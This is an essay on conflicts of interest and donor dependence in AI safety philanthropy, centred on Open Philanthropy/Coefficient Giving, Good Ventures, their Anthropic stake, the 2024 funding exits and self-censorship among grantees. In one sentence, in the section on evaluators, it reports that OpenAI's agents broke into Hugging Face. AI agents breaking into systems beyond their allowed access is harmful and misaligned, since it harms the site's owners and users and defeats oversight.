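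Coefficient Giving has acknowledged the problem, at least for new investments. In October 2026 it promised to give any equity it receives from for-profit AI and biosecurity companies directly to a charity that distributes mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). It says it wants to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent" by ensuring that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies it funds.

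This is a good remedy because a malaria charity has no say over AI grants. But Coefficient Giving has supported the charity for 15 years, and a windfall for it could free some of Coefficient Giving's money for other causes. A larger problem is that the promise applies only "going forward", which excludes the shares that Moskovitz and Tuna bought in 2021. Giving those away too could cost AI safety billions of dollars. Selling them gradually would remove most of the conflict of interest and keep the money, and the stock market listing has made that far easier.

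### Friends, recusal and the limits of disclosure

One LessWrong critic argued that friendships are often a bigger conflict of interest than money, and worried more about personal ties between senior people at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic than about the shares. A donor can give shares away, but few people would end a friendship to satisfy an ethics policy, so the usual solution is to have someone else make the decision.

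Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires each grant investigator to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and financial interests that could overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and recommends a response to each conflict. The mildest response is to tell the other people who must approve the grant. If the tie is closer, an independent reviewer may evaluate the grant, or the investigator may have to withdraw. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list or use confidential information to trade.

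Coefficient Giving's policy now generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests they act as observers instead, so a repeat of the OpenAI arrangement would meet resistance. But that guidance concerns nonprofit boards, and Anthropic is a company, so the legal team would presumably have handled Muehlhauser's former seat as a separate case. The policy also covers only staff, and the largest financial interest came from the donors.

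Outsiders also have no way to check how well the conflict-of-interest policy works. The 2017 grant page publicly disclosed who lived together. The current policy requires disclosure to managers, approvers and lawyers, but its public summary includes no commitment to publish individual conflicts or recusals. Because the approval chain is shorter, fewer people would have a chance to notice an undisclosed friendship.

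### Would it fund critics of the companies?

Recusal doesn't help when a funder and a grantee share an outlook, because the replacement reviewer probably shares it too. In 2017, Open Philanthropy listed its agreement with OpenAI's leaders among its published reasons for the grant to OpenAI. Some critics also charge that Open Philanthropy steered talented people towards strategies the AI companies found comfortable.

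Muehlhauser rejected the idea that his team protects the companies. In late 2024, some months after leaving Anthropic's board, he wrote that leading AI companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity" and that their safety precautions were inadequate. He said that several grantees regularly criticised the companies, but that such criticism was still too rare. He added that organisations funded on his team's advice often supported policies that nearly all the leading companies opposed.

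He later posted a colleague's list of examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies. A reader asked whether one person on the list, a journalist, had ever been a grantee. The list refutes the claim that nobody who takes this money can criticise an AI company, but it cannot show how many grantees kept quiet, because the colleague was looking for criticism.

A fairer test would compare how grantees treat Anthropic with how they treat OpenAI. Habryka's impression was that grantees could criticise OpenAI freely, because its relationship with Open Philanthropy had already collapsed, but that criticising Anthropic was slightly risky, especially for anyone who told it to stop. This was one well-connected critic's guess, and it is less convincing now that Moskovitz himself tells Anthropic to slow down. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between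 the company and the safety movement that helped create it. If the split lasts, the shared outlook will be a weaker objection to future grants than to those made from 2021 to 2024.

### Who pays the evaluators?

The same money supports some of the outsiders who examine AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company brought in two groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because the next wave of money for groups like Redwood depends on what those companies are worth.

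Redwood is a poor example of bias, however, because Moskovitz's known stake is in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so any financial pressure from that stake would favour a harsh report on OpenAI. The concern would be stronger if Redwood were investigating Anthropic. A fall in AI shares could make a renewal of Redwood's funding smaller, but it would not cancel a grant Redwood already had. Stan's argument is more convincing as a warning about the field's future income than as a reason to distrust this inquiry.

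Bass makes a much stronger accusation about METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, saying it is "on Anthropic's payroll" because it depends on organisations enriched by Anthropic's shares. Even if Good Ventures did fund METR, a grant from a shareholder would not be a payment from the company. It is also unclear how far METR has relied on such funding. One participant in the LessWrong discussions listed it among Open Philanthropy's main technical grantees, but Habryka wrote that METR had mostly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest.

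Habryka estimated that a very large fraction of the money from funders other than Open Philanthropy had gone to METR and to ARC, a research group that was also avoiding Open Philanthropy's money. If he is right, METR's caution left less for other groups that wanted an alternative.

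## Does dependence on one donor narrow what the field studies and says?

The shortage of other funders mattered more after June 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work that it had supported or that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore. Critics saw this as evidence of a funding monoculture, in which a field depends so heavily on one funder that it takes on the funder's views and limits. The withdrawals are the clearest test of that criticism because the donors, rather than the grantmakers, made the decision.

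### The exits of June 2024

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would also stop expanding into new causes in the near term. It said working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin" and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

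Good Ventures was then giving roughly $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so 5% was about $30 million. A much smaller sum can be most of a small field's funding. Suppose everyone working on some neglected question had $5 million a year between them, $4 million of it from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures left, they would lose 80% of their income, while its total giving would fall by less than 1%.

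Neither organisation published a list of the exits, as Tremlett (2024) pointed out that November in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Grantees and commenters pieced together a list, and the funder confirmed only some of it.

| Area reported as affected | Public confirmation |
|---|---|
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally) | Berger said staff had wanted to explore it and Good Ventures did not plan to fund it |
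| Insects and other invertebrates | Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of work he was not yet convinced by |
| Wild animals | None from the funder, but a grantee, Wild Animal Initiative, described its loss |
| Rationalist community | Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for it |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures was reluctant to fund some kinds |
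| Human genetic engineering | None; Habryka reported it |

Wild Animal Initiative later found another funder to fill its funding gap through 2026. Berger apologised to the affected grantees and wrote that "such a high degree of reliance on one funder" was a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes.

### What was Moskovitz trying to protect?

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted a franker explanation. Habryka guessed that the couple did not think the abandoned work was valuable, and that they had strong opinions about anything that could hurt their reputation or was "weird" enough to cause them other problems. Moskovitz replied that the second guess was "basically right", but withdrew this when readers took it to mean that he was worried about publicity. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He had been agreeing with the part about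 other problems, and Habryka said that he, too, had meant more than publicity.

Moskovitz has since deleted his account, and some copies of the thread show his comments as anonymous, but a copy of his profile still has several of the most important ones under his name. In one, he described his anxiety about "potential retribution from our national political work". In another, he wrote, "I do want agency over our grants", and said he was tired of discovering he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He wasn't convinced that money spent on insects would do more good than money spent on chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about insects take over.

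His explanation fits the exits better than fear of bad press alone. One commenter noted that most of the hostile coverage had been about existential risk from AI and the collapse of FTX, yet Good Ventures kept funding AI safety. But reputation clearly played some part. Moskovitz said he had cut areas that combined "low conviction" with "highest pain potential", and he placed himself in the "less is less" school of PR.

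Habryka's more serious objection was that Good Ventures had blacklisted groups for their associations as well as their subjects. He said that his own organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, could no longer get a grant for its work on AI safety. Habryka therefore had a stake in the argument, but Moskovitz largely accepted his description. Moskovitz had first tried to remove troublesome grants with "a scalpel", found that he could not predict which ones would cause trouble, and decided that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". A group could therefore lose funding for useful safety research because of its associations, which was not clear from the announcement's description of leaving "sub-causes".

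Habryka also blamed Open Philanthropy for the lack of alternatives. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to help donors besides Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, give to similar causes. Open Philanthropy declined to pay for their development and operations, and he said its staff had discouraged him from working on them. One commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to cover those costs, and Habryka agreed that refusing the money was "not a crazy decision". He put more weight on the discouragement, which he had picked up mostly from conversations. Moskovitz said he was sorry if that had happened and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He also offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board if that would make it more independent, but he is still on it.

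### Would an endowment have helped?

One commenter suggested that Good Ventures give a large lump sum to a legally independent grantmaker. If the grantmaker funded something strange, the donors could say they had no control over the choice. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, but that his team had told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that answer.

His example was Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney. In 2019 the donors had made a grant to a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin. Moskovitz said that he had not even voted for him, but that many people in the city reviled the couple for backing him. A public statement had helped only a little. (This comment appears without a name in the surviving copies, but its author writes as the donor, and Habryka's reply refers to "your and Cari's reputation".)

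The example is good evidence that an endowment would not protect the donors' reputation but, as Habryka pointed out, an endowment might still help the field. An independent body could keep funding work on digital minds or wild animals after the couple had lost interest, and nobody would need to guess the couple's views. But the couple would have to give up the control over grants that Moskovitz had just said he wanted. He did not rule out returning to the idea if several donors could not be found in other ways.

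### How one donor's limits could spread

The exits affected only some of the field, but a monoculture could affect people who were never refused a grant. Moskovitz declined to explain individual decisions because he thought critics would use the details against him, and said he would "choose to be less legible instead". An applicant who doesn't know where the limits are has good reason to stay well away from them. Muehlhauser, trying to correct misconceptions, wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why his team turned someone down were wrong, but even a wrong guess can change what someone proposes next.

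The same pressure could affect Open Philanthropy's own estimates. Habryka suggested that staff who must stay on good terms with a donor will gradually underrate whatever the donor dislikes. Berger told the Forum that staff would need a stronger case for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka later argued that a grant now had to be *obviously* safe for the donors' reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

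Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy's AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough, and that grantees sometimes argued for nearly opposite policies. Open Philanthropy had also supported hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. This is strong evidence against the idea that it funds only people who share its views. Habryka made a narrower claim, that criticising Open Philanthropy was fairly safe but criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures could lose someone a grant. He offered this as his best guess and did not name anyone who had lost a grant this way.

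The best evidence of self-censorship comes from Moskovitz. After Habryka described how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz replied that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which he had not intended and would try to reduce. Even this is partly second-hand, because Moskovitz did not work from the office and was trusting Habryka's account of the people who did.

People also sometimes hold back criticism for reasons unrelated to grants. Michael Dickens, who began a long discussion of Open Philanthropy on LessWrong in late 2024, avoided the site for three days afterward because he expected other users to be angry with him. He had thought his post had only about a 25% chance of being valuable.

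Nearly all of this evidence is testimony, much of it from people who give out the money or have lost it. The closest thing to a survey was Tremlett's request for affected organisations to come forward, and much of the resulting thread was an argument about politics. An anonymous survey of grantees, or a comparison of the proposals researchers wrote before and after June 2024, would be a more systematic test, though neither would fully capture the projects that people never proposed.

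### Blunt warnings and company safety policies

Dickens accused Open Philanthropy of being reluctant to fund anyone trying to stop the leading AI companies. Habryka wrote that he could not think of anyone who had shaped the field of AI safety and could still get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they thought most important, though he soon allowed for a few exceptions. The organisations he considered shut out included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, and, with much less confidence, Redwood Research.

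Later grants contradict part of that list. Coefficient Giving has since made large grants to Redwood and to Resolution. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, is one of the early safety researchers another participant had named. Habryka may still have been right about 2024, because the funder had far more to give when it made these grants. But it did not shut out the field's early figures completely or permanently.

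Another participant, whose main concern was policy, had seen Open Philanthropy "attempt to block or restrain" several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. He did not name the efforts, and he thought the blocking had become less severe. He described a culture in which people checked with each other before acting and criticised action more readily than inaction. He doubted that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety would have organised its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI if he had been deeply embedded in Open Philanthropy's circle. Yet Open Philanthropy's review of that year mentioned the centre when describing how its own early commitment to AI safety had raised awareness of the risks.

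There is a reasonable case for some restraint. The same critic acknowledged that many people who understood the arguments about advanced AI had little or no policy experience, and that Open Philanthropy's gatekeeping might sometimes have prevented harm. A clumsy campaign could make lawmakers less willing to listen to the next group, and it is more likely to be funded when there are ten large funders than when there is one, because only one has to agree. A commenter on the Forum made a similar point about FTX, whose rapid spending had gone partly to projects that made effective altruism look bad.

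This defence depends on the funder having good judgement, because a funder can block a valuable but unusual project just as easily. Moskovitz wrote in the same Forum discussion that he did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgement. Such doubts from its main donor make it hard to argue that the rest of the field should have accepted a single gatekeeper.

The policy critic also accused Open Philanthropy of steering people into work on evaluations and responsible scaling policies because it trusted the AI companies too much. Evaluations test what a model can do. In a responsible scaling policy, a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The critic predicted that within a few years this would look like a mistake.

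He may be right that the funder favoured this work, but he did not show that trust in the companies was the reason. Someone who distrusted the companies could also want outsiders to test their models. Muehlhauser wrote that most of the AI money had gone to training people and to basic research, because his team was so uncertain about which risks mattered most and what would reduce them. The concern about dependence holds even if the motives were good. If the dominant funder chooses the wrong priorities, much of the field ends up working on them, whereas with several large funders more people would probably have been working on something else.

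### Did it avoid the political right?

Habryka wrote in Dickens's thread that Open Philanthropy "does not want to fund anything that is even slightly right of center" in policy. He blamed Moskovitz's role as a major Democratic donor. When a commenter repeated the charge in Tremlett's thread, Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied "This is false" and gave no evidence. Another commenter pointed to a grant for Civita, a Norwegian think tank, which Habryka reasonably said had no bearing on American politics.

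Habryka then gave a chatbot a list of 151 Open Philanthropy grants since January 2024 and asked it to find any to right-of-centre political groups in the United States. It found none. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, suggested asking the same question about the left, and the chatbot identified 11, about 7% of the total. They included grants to two groups that want more housing built, a trade association for plant-based food and a health charity linked to the Clintons. None of the 11 concerned AI, so the exercise provides almost no evidence on whether the funder's AI policy work leaned left. Some of the labels are also doubtful, since building more housing has supporters in both parties.

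Muehlhauser first wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre AI work "to several funders", without saying whether Good Ventures was one of them. When a reader asked, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and "pretty far" from where Habryka had placed them. Good Ventures also funded work that engaged Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships.

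He thought the reluctance made little difference because other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions. His team had searched for years and found few right-of-centre proposals that seemed likely to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. One reason was that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre, regardless of who funded them.

If conservatives believed the main donor would not fund them, that could also explain the shortage of proposals. Someone who had heard Habryka's version might never have started a group for Muehlhauser to find. The reader who had questioned Muehlhauser thought a donor was entitled to refuse such work, but that one this important should say so openly. People could then look for other funders, or decide to earn money and donate it themselves. Muehlhauser's answer gave them some of that information, but only after critics had pressed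 for it.

### Too few grantmakers

Some of the gaps in the field arose because Open Philanthropy had too few qualified grantmakers. Peter Favaloro, who worked on its technical safety grants, agreed with a critic that the programme had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity". It had struggled to hire people with enough technical knowledge. But he also said that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

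Open Philanthropy had so few grantmakers that one person's circumstances could affect a whole area of research. Ajeya Cotra had been the main technical grantmaker, and Habryka said that a conflict of interest involving her and Paul Christiano kept Open Philanthropy from funding ARC, Christiano's research group. In a larger team, a colleague might have made the decision instead.

Favaloro was building a new team at the time, and Coefficient Giving counted more than 200 technical grants in 2025, which suggests that capacity became a much smaller problem. But more staff do not necessarily bring more varied judgement. One listener to the podcast argued that donors who cannot assess unusual research will hire evaluators who share their taste, and that those evaluators will learn to please them. This was speculation, but Moskovitz had admitted that he could not connect his first impressions of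 grants to how they turned out.

### The partial reversal

On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds again. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research into the long-term future, though only case by case for now. He did not think this was "a huge update", because Open Philanthropy was increasingly working with other donors. He did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationalist community.

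The reversal weakens the argument that Good Ventures had permanently closed off these subjects, but it also shows how much depended on the couple's preferences. Good Ventures had said in 2024 that the exits did not reflect the value of the work, and Berger's update included no new evidence on that question. For about 15 months, a researcher who wanted to study digital minds had little prospect of funding from the field's largest donor, and one who changed subjects in that time may not return.
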